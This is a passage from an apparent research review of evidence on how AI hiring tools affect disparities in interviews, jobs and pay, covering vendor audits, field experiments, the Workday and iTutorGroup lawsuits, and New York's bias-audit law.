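Nobody applies to 495 jobs, so the researchers limited each person to models that had screened someone whose applications overlapped with the person's own, as a rough guide to the jobs each person might want. Applicants then needed 25 applications to bring their chance of systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the models' decisions had been independent. They would need more to be confident of an interview, because a recommendation only brings them to a recruiter's attention.

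### Why the vendor's earlier audits passed

pymetrics had already passed an outside audit. In the summer of 2020, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), examined its source code and the files from seven completed client projects. They confirmed that the models did not use race or gender as inputs and that the code applied the four-fifths rule correctly. They also tried to get a biased model past the checks by feeding in manipulated data about a client's staff, and failed. Before a model went live, a data scientist had to answer more than 100 questions about it, and a colleague had to review the answers.

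pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the auditors' university, and four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company. The auditors took precautions, such as collecting the money before they delivered their findings and keeping their tests secret. The limits on what they examined matter more than the payment.

pymetrics tested each model before launch on a group of people from its own database, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each protected group. If the lowest group's pass rate was at least 0.8 times the highest group's, the model could go live. But the people who apply for a particular job may play differently from a balanced sample of past players. A model that only just passed the first test could easily fail among real applicants. pymetrics told the auditors that it retested models on real applicants and replaced any that failed, but the audit did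 not cover this step.

The two studies are compatible because the software could have run the check as the company described while some positions still showed adverse impact in use. A model that pymetrics later withdrew would also still appear in Bommasani and colleagues' records, which cover four years.

The company's own researchers had also studied about 400,000 real candidates whom 60 models had screened for 26 employers. They reported an average ratio of 0.93 between Black and white candidates. They argued that the models should be compared with the standardised tests that large employers already used, many of which have much wider racial gaps. By that standard, an imperfect model built to limit the gap could still be an improvement.

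That argument may be correct, and Bommasani and colleagues' study can't refute it, because it has no record of how the same applicants would have done with a different test or a human recruiter. But the average is less reassuring because the ratios varied between models, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If they roughly followed a bell curve, about one model in ten would have been below 0.8. That is close to the 10.6% that the later study found, so the company's figures may have contained the same problem. The company's current owner, Harver, did not respond to a request for comment, according to Lichtenberg.

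Bommasani and colleagues also had no measure of job performance. Bana advises employers to let a random sample of applicants through the first stage and see how they do, which would show what both the applicants and the company lose because of the filter. Researchers could also use the cut-off at 0.5 to estimate how a recommendation affects hiring, as a later section explains.

### Who sees the advert

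People can lose a chance at a job before they apply, because a platform's software selects who sees the advert. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) summarises the main studies. Datta and colleagues (2015) found that women saw fewer adverts for high-paying jobs. Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) placed an advert for science and technology careers that was open equally to men and women, but more men saw it. They attributed this largely to other advertisers paying more to reach women. Software that buys the cheapest views will therefore show a job advert to more men, even if nobody involved prefers men for the job.

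Imana and colleagues (2021) found that a platform's own ad system can reproduce an occupation's existing gender split, whatever audience the advertiser chooses. Ad prices don't fully explain this, since the system matches people to jobs that others of their gender already do.

An ordinary test for adverse impact would miss a gap in who sees a job advert, because it counts only people who applied. Suppose that 60,000 men and 40,000 women see an advert, 1% of each group apply, and the employer interviews 10% of the applicants from each group. It interviews 60 men and 40 women. The impact ratio is 1 because the interview rates are equal, even though the advert reached 50% more men than women.

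Platforms can correct skewed advert delivery without changing who is eligible to see an advert. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a system that Meta agreed to use after the US Department of Justice sued it over skewed delivery of housing adverts. The system compares the people who actually see an advert with the audience that could have seen it. If men are over-represented, it changes its bids to show the advert to fewer men or more women. The system also covers adverts for jobs and credit.

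The studies of advert delivery measure who sees an advert, so the effect on employment remains uncertain. Someone who doesn't see an advert on one site may find the same job on another or hear about it from a friend. Missing an advert probably matters most for jobs that employers advertise in only one place.

### Unequal pay under a formula that ignores gender

Pay can also differ when the software applies the same rule to everyone. The clearest example comes from *The Gender Earnings Gap in the Gig Economy* by Cook, Diamond and colleagues (2021), a study of more than a million Uber drivers in the United States. Uber supplied the data, and some of the researchers had worked for the company.

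At the time, a fixed formula set drivers' pay. They earned a base amount for each trip plus a rate for each mile and minute, with a higher multiple when demand was strong. The formula did not include gender, and drivers did not negotiate. Men still earned about 7% more per hour than women.

The researchers attributed essentially the whole gap to three differences between the drivers:

- Men had more experience on the platform, partly because women tended to leave sooner. Experienced drivers had learned where and when to work and which trips to avoid.
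- Men more often drove in areas that paid better, largely because of where they lived.
- Men drove about 2% faster, which let them finish each trip and start the next one sooner. This accounted for about half of the gap.

The researchers found no evidence that passengers' discrimination contributed to it.

An audit that changed only the gender on a driver's account would find no difference in pay for the same trips, so the model gap would be zero even though the disparity is 7%. Gaebler and colleagues found the reverse for teaching applications, where an LLM's ratings differed by race and gender but the pass rates at the lower mark hardly did.

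Uber's pay formula ignores gender, but there are still reasons to question it. Uber chose to reward speed, and a different balance between the per-mile and per-minute rates would have changed how much drivers gained from driving faster. Some women may also have avoided well-paid areas or hours because they felt unsafe, so "preference" does not fully describe their choice. Neither point implies that the software pays a woman less than a man for the same trip.

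The data run from 2015 to 2017, and Uber has since changed how it sets drivers' pay, so the size of the gap may be out of date. It also doesn't carry over to salaried jobs, where driving speed is irrelevant and people can negotiate. But a company that found a 7% gender gap in its own payroll similarly couldn't tell from that figure alone whether its pay software favoured men, its managers did, or men and women were doing different work.

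## Field experiments inside employers and job platforms

Records from a deployed system show whom the software recommended, but not whom the employer would have chosen without it. An employer can measure the software's effect by randomly assigning some applicants to it and the rest to the usual process. If one group then gets more offers than the other, by more than chance would explain, the software must have caused the difference. Economists call this a field experiment because it takes place in real hiring.

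Unlike audits, most of these trials compare the software with the people it replaces. Suppose recruiters pass 20% of men and 14% of equally qualified women. Switching to a model that passes 20% of the men and 17% of the women would halve the gap, from six percentage points to three. At an employer whose recruiters already passed 20% of both, the same model would create a three-point gap.

### Algorithms that choose whom to interview

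*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) tested a résumé-screening algorithm at a multinational company hiring software engineers. The company trained the algorithm on four years of applications to predict who would receive an offer. The algorithm then scored about 40,000 new applicants and gave about 800 of them at least a 10% chance of an offer. Half of the 800, chosen at random, automatically got an interview. The other half went to the company's human screeners as usual. Neither the interviewers nor the applicants knew about the trial.

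The screeners chose about 50% of the candidates they received. The guarantee raised the share interviewed by 30 percentage points, and the remaining 20% or so withdrew. The extra candidates, whom the algorithm scored highly but the screeners would have rejected, passed their interviews 37% of the time. The guarantee therefore raised the share of these high-scoring applicants who got an offer by about 11 points (0.30 × 37%). The extra candidates were also 18% more likely to accept an offer, and those who joined added and deleted more code per day than colleagues the screeners had picked.

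Cowgill writes that the algorithm increased the hiring of women, racial minorities and people without referrals or elite degrees, but the draft gives no figures by race or gender. The guarantee changed the outcome for only about 120 people (30% of 400), so an estimate for any one group would be imprecise. The extra candidates were 12% less likely to show signs of a competing offer when they negotiated their salaries. Employers in this market usually negotiate only to match such offers, so some of them may have started on lower pay.

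Cowgill argues that the algorithm, which had learned from the screeners' past choices, can correct their prejudices rather than copy them if the screeners were inconsistent enough. Suppose screeners prefer graduates of famous colleges, but only 20% of those graduates would pass the interview, compared with 40% of graduates of little-known colleges. For each interview slot, the screeners choose between one candidate of each kind. The company records who got an offer and counts everyone else as a failure.

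If the screeners choose the little-known college 40% of the time, perhaps because their mood varies, 16% of those candidates get an offer (0.4 × 40%), compared with 12% of the others (0.6 × 20%). An algorithm trained on these records will favour the little-known colleges. If the screeners choose them only 25% of the time, the figures are 10% and 15%. The algorithm will then learn the prejudice and apply it every time, which is worse than what the screeners did. In general, it favours the stronger group only if

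q × p₁ > (1 − q) × p₀

where q is how often screeners choose the stronger group, and p₁ and p₀ are the stronger and weaker groups' pass rates. In this example, q must be above one-third.

For the same reason, the weights inside an algorithm do not reliably show whom it helps. An algorithm that deducts points for inexperience will still help inexperienced applicants if the screeners penalized inexperience more. In the trial, the weight on a characteristic often had the opposite sign from the algorithm's effect on people who had it.

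*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) studied what happens when an algorithm is designed to experiment instead of relying on inconsistency in the human decisions it learns from. The study was a simulation, not a trial, and used records of 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between 2016 and 2019. The researchers trained two algorithms on the first two years of applications and had them choose interviewees from the later ones.

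The standard algorithm picked the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired if interviewed. The exploring algorithm added a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

Uncertainty is greatest for people whose backgrounds are rare in the training data. Both algorithms updated their predictions as results came in. About 13% of the later applicants were Black or Hispanic. The third column below shows their selection rate divided by the combined rate for white and Asian applicants.

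| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic share of interviewees | Relative selection rate | Interviewees hired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 0.69 | 10% |
| Standard algorithm | 4.2% | 0.29 | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring algorithm | 24.3% | 2.15 | 27% (estimate) |

Both algorithms seem much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire, and both would have interviewed more women. But they have opposite effects on Black and Hispanic applicants. An employer that looked only at the hiring rate would choose the standard algorithm and widen the disparity. The exploring algorithm's gains for Black and Hispanic applicants came largely at the expense of Asian applicants, whose share of interviews fell from 57% to 43%. Its relative selection rate of 2.15 is far enough above 1 to fail the four-fifths rule in the other direction.

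The hiring rates for the algorithms are estimates because nobody knows how the applicants whom recruiters rejected would have done. Li and colleagues inferred their chances from similar applicants who were interviewed. This would be misleading if recruiters had noticed weaknesses that the data missed. The researchers could check for this because the company assigned applicants to screeners at random, and some screeners were much stricter than others. Applicants chosen by strict screeners did no better in interviews than those chosen by lenient ones, so recruiters probably weren't spotting hidden weaknesses.

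The study measures an applicant's quality by whether the company hired them, so any bias in the company's interviews also affects the results. The bonus shrinks as the algorithm learns about each kind of applicant, so if the new groups did worse in interviews, the algorithm would eventually stop choosing them.

### Interviews conducted by AI

In a much larger trial, *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm's 70,000 applicants were randomly assigned to an interview with an AI voice agent, one with a human recruiter, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters judged every interview, along with a standardised test, and made the decisions. The jobs were entry-level customer service roles in the Philippines, according to ERE's *AI Outperformed Human Interviewers in a New Field Study* (2025).

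AI interviews led to 12% more job offers, 18% more people starting work and 17% more still employed after 30 days, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *AI-led job interviews* (2025). Professional recruiters had predicted the opposite. The retention figure matters because recruiters could have made more offers by being less careful, but then more of the new staff would probably have left.

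These figures combine all applicants, so they don't show whether men and women, or older and younger people, benefited equally. A 12% rise in offers could narrow a disparity, widen it or leave it unchanged. The trial was large enough to detect fairly small differences between big groups.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) reports on two smaller trials on micro1, a recruitment platform whose LLM interviews candidates for 30 to 40 minutes and rates their skills. In the first, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed the AI interview. The researchers then randomly assigned each applicant to recruiters who saw the AI's report or to recruiters who saw only the résumé and a résumé score. A hiring manager interviewed everyone on the shortlists without knowing which recruiter had chosen whom. Of the candidates chosen with the report,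 46% passed, compared with 29% of those chosen without it.

The second trial randomised 34,493 applicants for a junior developer job before the AI interview, so its result also includes the effect of applicants dropping out. The pass rate was 20 percentage points higher for finalists from the AI process, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to +43 points, so this result alone could be chance. The interval for the first trial's 17.5-point difference is about 1 to 34 points.

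These estimates are too imprecise to show much about group differences. If half the first trial's finalists had been women and half men, the standard error would rise from 8.5 points for the overall effect to about 12 for each sex and 17 for the difference between them. The report would have to help one sex by about 33 points more than the other for the difference to be statistically significant. Having thousands of applicants doesn't help, because the estimate includes only the few who reached the final interview.

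### Who completes the application

About 75% of the people micro1 invited to an AI interview never completed it. Aka and colleagues found that gender, education, experience and résumé quality together explained less than 1% of the variation in who dropped out. Other trials have examined whether AI discourages women in particular.

For *Does Artificial Intelligence Help or Hurt Gender Diversity?* (2024), Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci advertised a real web developer job in the United States and received 726 applications. They invited all the applicants to answer five interview questions in writing. They told some applicants, chosen at random, that AI would assess their answers and others that a hiring team would, with no other difference between the groups.

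When applicants expected human assessors, 52% of women and 60% of men completed the interview. When they expected AI, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher for women and 13 points lower for men. In a separate survey of technology workers, women expected more bias from human assessors than from AI, while men did not, which may partly explain the result. Women made up 29% of those who completed the AI version and 22% of those who completed the human one, though this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.11). The sample included only about 170 women, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

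If the effect is real, an employer could use a tool that is biased against women and still hire a larger share of women than it would with human assessors. Suppose 240 women and 760 men apply, the same mix as in this trial. At the measured completion rates, about 124 women and 459 men would finish the human version, and 167 women and 363 men would finish the AI version. If human assessors passed men and women at equal rates, women would make up a larger share of successful candidates under the AI tool unless it passed them at less than about 0.6 times the rate for men. Auditors would be right to call a tool with a ratio that low badly biased, and the women it rejected would have reason to complain.

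But the effect did not reappear in a later, larger trial by some of the same researchers. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) advertised three technology jobs in 2024 and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to different next steps. Some only had to confirm they were still interested. Others had a live online interview or recorded their answers for later assessment. The researchers told those making recordings whether AI or a person would assess them.

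| Next step | Completed it |
|---|---|
| Confirm interest | 85% |
| Live online interview | 68% |
| Recorded interview | 40% |

Telling applicants that AI would assess the recording lowered completion by 3 points, which was not statistically significant, and men and women did not respond differently. The recorded format itself did affect men and women differently. Women were 5.1 points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but equally likely to confirm their interest.

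A tool can therefore widen a disparity without treating anyone's answers differently. If 43% of invited men and 38% of invited women complete the recording, and the tool passes a quarter of each group's recordings, the impact ratio is 1 among those assessed but 0.88 among everyone invited.

*Human–AI Evaluation and Gender Transparency* (Irlenbusch, Rau and Rilke, 2026) found that AI assessment slightly discouraged both sexes from applying, in an online experiment with 1,191 people in the UK rather than in real recruitment. Participants wrote a short application and chose between a guaranteed £4 and applying for a "job" that paid £16 to the best of four candidates and nothing to the others. When GPT-4o alone would judge the applications, the share applying fell from 33.4% to 28.8% among women and from 33.1% to 30.0% among men. When a person made the final decision after seeing GPT-4o's score,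 neither sex applied significantly less often than with a human alone.

Women who had avoided competition in an earlier task applied less often when GPT-4o was involved, although GPT-4o gave this group the highest scores. Some of the women who did not apply would therefore have done well.

The three studies don't agree on whether AI assessment attracts or deters women. This may be because typing answers feels different from recording them, or because opinions about AI changed between the first trial, which began in 2021, and the later studies. What applicants have heard about bias could also matter. Irlenbusch and colleagues cite research in which women were less willing to apply when they knew that an algorithm might be biased, and in which an algorithm corrected for bias removed the gender gap in applications. An employer can't assume that its applicants will respond like those in any one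 of these experiments.

### Two sets of scores for the same interviews

Both technology trials also compared how AI and people judged the applicants. In the earlier one, people who worked in technology companies scored the written interviews. They gave women lower scores than men when they could see names, but the gap disappeared when the names were hidden or when they also saw the AI's scores. AI raised women's share of the top tenth of candidates by 160% through its combined effect on who applied and how people judged them.

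In this case, the AI seems to have reduced human bias by giving assessors a second opinion, but aggregate scores can't show how they used it. The assessors also did not decide who got the job, so the results apply only to how candidates were ranked.

In the later trial, four professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool independently scored 1,019 recorded interviews. The tool used only transcripts, not applicants' faces, voices or résumés. The table shows who would have been on a shortlist of the top-scoring quarter. "Under-represented" means mainly Black and Hispanic applicants.

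| Group of candidates | Men | Under-represented minorities |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone interviewed | 59% | 32% |
| Recruiters' top quarter | 62.9% | 30.3% |
| AI's top quarter | 48.1% | 37.4% |

Replacing the recruiters with the AI would have raised women's share of the shortlist by about 15 percentage points. But the AI's shortlist differs more from the gender mix of the people interviewed than the recruiters' shortlist does. If men and women had answered equally well, the AI would be more biased than the recruiters.

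To test whether the AI or the recruiters scored applicants better, the researchers looked the applicants up on LinkedIn a year later. An AI score one standard deviation higher was associated with a 7.2 percentage point higher chance of having a new job or role, compared with 3.9 points for the recruiters' scores. The AI's scores predicted this about equally well for men and women. The scores could still be unfair, because they could rank women accurately among themselves and still be slightly too high or too low for all of them. Getting a job elsewhere also depends on other employers, who may have their own biases, and on how hard someone looks for work.

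### When recruiters can overrule the software

In Cowgill's trial, screeners who judged high-scoring candidates without knowing the algorithm's choice approved 60% of those who had not withdrawn. Screeners who knew it had recommended an interview approved 85%. By the measure used earlier for laboratory experiments, adherence was (85 − 60) / (100 − 60), or about 0.6. This is lower than the 0.81 that Wilson and colleagues found with severely biased recommendations, but high for experienced staff who knew nothing about how well the algorithm worked. However, the screeners' approval had no consequences, because these candidates were already getting an interview.

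The screeners' own ratings helped predict who would pass the interview, but they added nothing once the algorithm's score was included. At this company, more human discretion would probably have led to worse choices, and it might also have led to fewer of the unconventional candidates the algorithm favoured.

Hoffman, Kahn and Li reached a similar conclusion about job tests that score applicants' answers to multiple-choice questions. According to Aka and colleagues' summary, managers who overruled the scores hired people who stayed for less time than those the test would have selected. The managers may have had useful information about some applicants, but overall their exceptions made the results worse.

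Neither finding shows that overruling the test is bad for equality. A manager could make exceptions mostly for friends of current staff, which would tend to preserve the existing mix, or mostly for people whom the test treats unfairly, and length of employment doesn't distinguish between the two. The recruiters' fairer lists in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* suggest that discretion can sometimes help. To find out which pattern applies, an employer would have to record for which candidates its managers overrule the test, in which direction, and what happens to those candidates.

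### Employers that agree to a trial

Employers that let researchers run a trial probably differ from those that don't. A company that suspects its software of rejecting too many Black applicants has a legal reason not to let anyone document it. Some of the companies that take part also have an interest in the result. Two of the four researchers behind the micro1 trials also worked for micro1, and the voice agent in the Philippines belonged to the recruitment firm that took part. Random assignment protects the comparison within each trial, but it doesn't make the participating employers representative of others.

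The jobs were also unusual, because the company Cowgill studied was short of engineers and made an offer to anyone who passed its interviews. An extra interview for one person therefore didn't take a job away from anyone else. But if a company has a single vacancy for a payroll manager and hires a woman whom an algorithm shortlisted, someone else doesn't get the job. A trial that follows only the extra candidates would measure her gain but not the other person's loss.

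## Court cases and compulsory bias audits

Lawsuits and regulations could produce data that researchers can't get by asking, because an employer can turn down a field experiment but can't easily ignore a court order to hand over its hiring records. So far, these sources have produced little. The case with the clearest account of harm involved a simple age limit, and the largest case, against the software company Workday, has not reached a finding on whether its AI disadvantages anyone.

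### Amazon and iTutorGroup

The most famous example of biased hiring software is a tool that Amazon built to rate CVs and then abandoned. According to ITPro's *Workday hit with claims its AI hiring systems are discriminatory*, Amazon trained it on a decade of hiring data that was mostly about men. The model learned to favour men and marked applicants down for signs that they were women, such as having attended a women's college. Reuters, which broke the story in 2018, reported that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

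The model was biased on either account, though nobody has identified a woman who lost an interview or a job because of it. The case is good evidence that a model can learn bias from past hiring, but it doesn't show how many people such a model has harmed.

In 2022 the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, sued iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company. The EEOC alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over, and that it had rejected more than 200 qualified applicants because of their age. One of them applied again with a more recent date of birth and otherwise identical details, and got an interview. This was in effect an audit experiment on a live system, though with only one pair of applications.

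The company settled in 2023 for $365,000, or less than $1,825 per rejected applicant, without admitting wrongdoing. If the allegations are right, the software certainly caused the rejections, because no recruiter could overrule it. We don't know how many of the 200 would otherwise have been hired. The case also provides little evidence about bias that a model learns from data, because a person wrote the age limit into the software.

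### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its screening tools and that all of them rejected him. One of the tools, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job posting and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low".

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let Mobley pursue a claim of disparate impact, meaning that a practice disadvantages a protected group whether or not anyone intended it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* quotes the judge's reasons, which included the sheer number of rejections and the fact that some had arrived outside business hours or within an hour of the application. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged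 facts are true, so the ruling means only that the claim is plausible.

A hundred rejections are weaker evidence of discrimination than they may seem. *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had this chance of an offer and the decisions were independent, only about 1 person in 2,700 would be rejected 100 times in a row. But popular jobs attract far more applicants per offer. If the chance of an offer were 2%, 13% of people would be rejected 100 times in a row, and if it were 1%, 37% would. A rejection within the hour suggests that no person read the application, but a rule set by the employer,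 such as requiring a licence, could produce one just as fast.

The age discrimination lawsuit against Workday covers people aged 40 or over whose applications Workday's AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened but did not recommend, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025). The court treats criteria that an employer chose itself differently from Workday's AI, and Workday is no more responsible for those criteria than the maker of a spreadsheet would be.

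More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. The plaintiffs have also asked to represent everyone affected by alleged discrimination based on race, sex, age and disability. In June 2026 the judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Workday says all the claims are false, that its tools consider only qualifications and that its customers make the decisions.

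In November 2026 Workday asked the judge to refuse the wider group claims and break up the age group. In its filings, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI ever scored most of the 15,000, that the plaintiffs' expert had no age data to analyse, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. The judge will hear both requests on March 9, 2027.

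Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. These figures show that people who apply through Workday are often not scored by its AI, but they are weak evidence that the AI is harmless. Most applications fail with or without the feature, so if a tool raised older applicants' rejection rate from 92% to 95%, their accounts of the two groups of employers would look almost identical. A useful comparison would need rejection rates for both older and younger applicants at each employer.

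No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate, and the public record doesn't establish that they cost Mobley or any other plaintiff a job.

### Claims against other vendors

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI*, a lawsuit against another company that scores applicants, concerns whether the scores count as consumer reports, like credit reports, under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. The claim doesn't depend on discrimination. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still described this legal theory as untested in October. If it succeeds, applicants could gain a right to see and dispute their scores. That would help individuals, but one person's score can't show a gap between groups.

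In March 2025, the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman who was denied a promotion at the software company Intuit after a video interview on HireVue's platform. HireVue replied that Intuit had not used its AI assessment. As with many of the Workday plaintiffs, the first dispute is whether an AI judged her at all. Applicants usually can't tell, and Claims Journal reports that experts give this as one reason there are few lawsuits.

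### Unequal treatment and lost jobs

To win a disparate-impact case, plaintiffs must identify a practice and show that it caused a significant disparity. This is close to what a researcher would want to know, but it doesn't require counting lost jobs. People who want a court to stop a practice need only show that it made them compete on unequal terms, not that they would otherwise have been hired.

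Suppose a tool recommends 30% of younger applicants and 20% of equally qualified older ones, and 1,000 older people apply. Because of the bias, 100 fewer of them are recommended. If a recommendation raises someone's chance of being hired from 1% to 7%, about six fewer older applicants are hired, and nobody can say which six would have got the jobs. The legal injury still covers all 1,000, because they all competed on unequal terms. A court would consider individual losses only when setting damages.

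Liability can also depend on matters unrelated to the size of the effect. An employer can defend a practice that causes a disparity by showing a sufficient business reason for it, and then the same six jobs are lost lawfully. Since October 2026, Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*). That rule affects who is liable, not how many people a model harms. Workday also disputes that job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. The judge refused an immediate appeal on this point in July 2026, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. A successful appeal later could end the age claim without anyone examining the software's effect on older people.

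Courts may also combine results that a researcher would keep separate. Judge Lin wrote that the case could proceed based on the software's net effect, even if some employers' results showed no discrimination. A net figure may be enough to establish liability, but it can hide adverse impact in particular jobs, as it did in the pymetrics records.

### Who holds the logs

In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant records from the other through discovery. The most useful record would list, for each application, the AI's score, whether the employer could see it, what the recruiter did next, any offer and salary, and the applicant's age, race and sex. Much of this information should already exist. Workday told the court that, with a customer's consent, it can look up an applicant's Candidate Skills Match score.

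The plaintiffs suing Workday have had difficulty getting its customers' applicant data. In May 2026 a magistrate judge refused to make Workday hand the data over because the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled it. In July the court found that Workday didn't possess the data either, even though it is stored on Workday's servers, because each customer's account is password-protected and Workday's contracts restrict its access. *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings* (Strydom, 2026) describes both rulings. *AI Hiring Litigation* (CDF Labor Law, 2026) notes that employers may still have to produce the data if subpoenaed. But some subpoenaed employers told the plaintiffs to ask Workday.

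The plaintiffs' lawyers were also slow. They had a list of Workday's customers from October 2025 but had not subpoenaed any employers by mid-January 2026, according to the district court's *Order Requiring Plaintiffs’ Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay* (2026).

Workday also doesn't have to disclose its own bias tests. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney–client privilege protects the tests because Workday's lawyers chose the data and used the results to give legal advice. It advises other companies to have lawyers direct their testing for the same reason. Companies that follow this advice may run more tests but publish fewer results. The court did order Workday to produce workforce and federal-contractor records about its own staff, since it uses the same tools in its own hiring, but a count of employees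 doesn't show which applicants the software rejected.

The district court's *Order Re Opt-In Plan* (2025) sets out another route, in which an administrator checks whether each person who wants to join applied to an employer that used Workday's AI, and the two sides then ask those employers what the AI recommended. The answers could settle who belongs in the lawsuit, but they would be a bad sample for measuring bias because they would cover only older people who volunteered for a lawsuit, with no younger applicants for comparison. Complete records from five employers would be more useful for measuring bias than partial records on all 15,000 plaintiffs.

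Even if the plaintiffs got the logs, researchers might not see them, because courts usually keep such material confidential. Researchers are more likely to see statistics in an expert's public report, but the case could settle before one is released.

### What New York makes employers publish

New York City's Local Law 144 is meant to produce public data without a lawsuit. Since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools have had to get an independent audit every year, publish a summary and notify applicants. The summary gives a selection rate and an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group and each combination of the two. For tools that produce a score, it gives the share of each group scoring above the median.

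Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18 and notices to applicants from only 13. The others weren't necessarily breaking the law, because the law covers only tools that largely determine the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer with a bad ratio has a reason to decide that its tool isn't covered, so the published results are probably better than the other employers' results would be.

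The city has done little to check compliance. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to Mills, but they are unlikely to deter a company that doesn't expect to be inspected.

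Even full compliance would not show what caused a gap. Suppose a summary shows that a tool selected 30% of men and 21% of women, a ratio of 0.70. The model might score women lower than equally qualified men, more women might have applied for jobs where few applicants of either sex are selected, or the men might have had more of the experience the employer asked for. Each cause would need a different remedy, but the published table would look the same. The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so differences in pass rates between those employers' jobs can further distort the total.

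Using the median can make a tool look fairer than it is in practice, because the same gap in scores can produce a lower ratio when an employer passes only a few applicants. The summaries also don't cover age or disability, or report who was hired, so even perfect summaries would not help decide Mobley's age claim.

### Records that new rules will create

The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk. Such systems will have to log their operation automatically, and employers will have to keep the logs they control for at least six months. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2, 2027. Six months is long enough to investigate a recent hiring round, but not to follow new employees' careers or to preserve evidence for a lawsuit as slow as Mobley's, which will be four years old by its hearing in March 2027.

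California's rules are more useful for this purpose because, since October 2025, employers there have had to keep data from automated hiring decisions for four years. Neither California nor the EU makes employers publish selection rates, so researchers will still depend on a court, a regulator or a willing company for the data.

In the United States, federal regulators are now less likely to ask for such records. An April 2025 executive order told the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. The order would still allow another case like iTutorGroup's, where the software allegedly applied an explicit age limit, but it leaves claims about models that produce unequal results without such a rule mostly to private plaintiffs and the states.

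Four years of scores will also be of limited use if the employer never recorded applicants' age or race. Judge Lin suggested estimating age from graduation years. That should work reasonably well for people who went to college at the usual age, but badly for those who studied later or left the date off for fear of age discrimination.

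## What it would take to measure the effect on jobs and pay

An audit experiment assigns names at random, so a consistent difference in the model's answers must come from the names. But those answers are the only outcome the researcher records. No employer considers the invented applicants, so even a flawless audit can't measure how many real people lose a job or part of their pay.

### Three quantities that are easy to confuse

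Suppose a model recommends some applicants for interview, and a recruiter sees its recommendations before deciding. The *model gap*, G, is the effect of the identity cue on the model's output:

G = share recommended under men's names − share recommended under women's names

The *effect of a recommendation*, E, is how much the output changes the recruiter's decision about the same applicants:

E = share interviewed if recommended − share interviewed if not recommended

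E is 0 if the recruiter ignores the model and 1 if they always follow it. If the recruiter moves the same fraction of the way towards the model's assessment of every applicant, E equals adherence.

The *change in disparity*, C, is what happens to the gap between groups when an employer adopts the tool:

C = (men's interview rate − women's interview rate, with the tool) − (the same difference, without the tool)

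A positive C means the tool has shifted interviews towards men. Unlike G, C concerns real applicants, who may differ in experience as well as in name. Job offers or salaries can replace interviews in the formula.

| Kind of study | What it estimates |
|---|---|
| Audit of a model | Model gap |
| Experiment that assigns recommendations to recruiters | Effect of a recommendation |
| Comparison of applicants just either side of a score cut-off | Effect of a recommendation near the cut-off |
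| Trial that uses the tool for some vacancies and not others | Change in disparity, if it reports results by group |
| Audit of an employer | Effect of a name on the whole hiring procedure |
| Records of a deployed system | Disparity with the tool, but not without it |

Only the trial that compares outcomes with and without the tool estimates C. Several of the field trials described earlier had a suitable comparison, but they were too small to measure C or did not report hiring by group.

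### Why multiplying the averages fails

To measure how a model's bias affects interviews, researchers need to know how often recruiters follow its advice in the jobs where it is biased. Suppose a model favours men by 10 points in half of all jobs, where recruiters ignore it, and has no gap in the other half, where they always follow it. On average, it favours men by 5 points and recruiters follow half of its advice. Multiplying those averages suggests that the bias gives men a 2.5-point advantage in interviews, but it has no effect because recruiters ignore all the biased advice.

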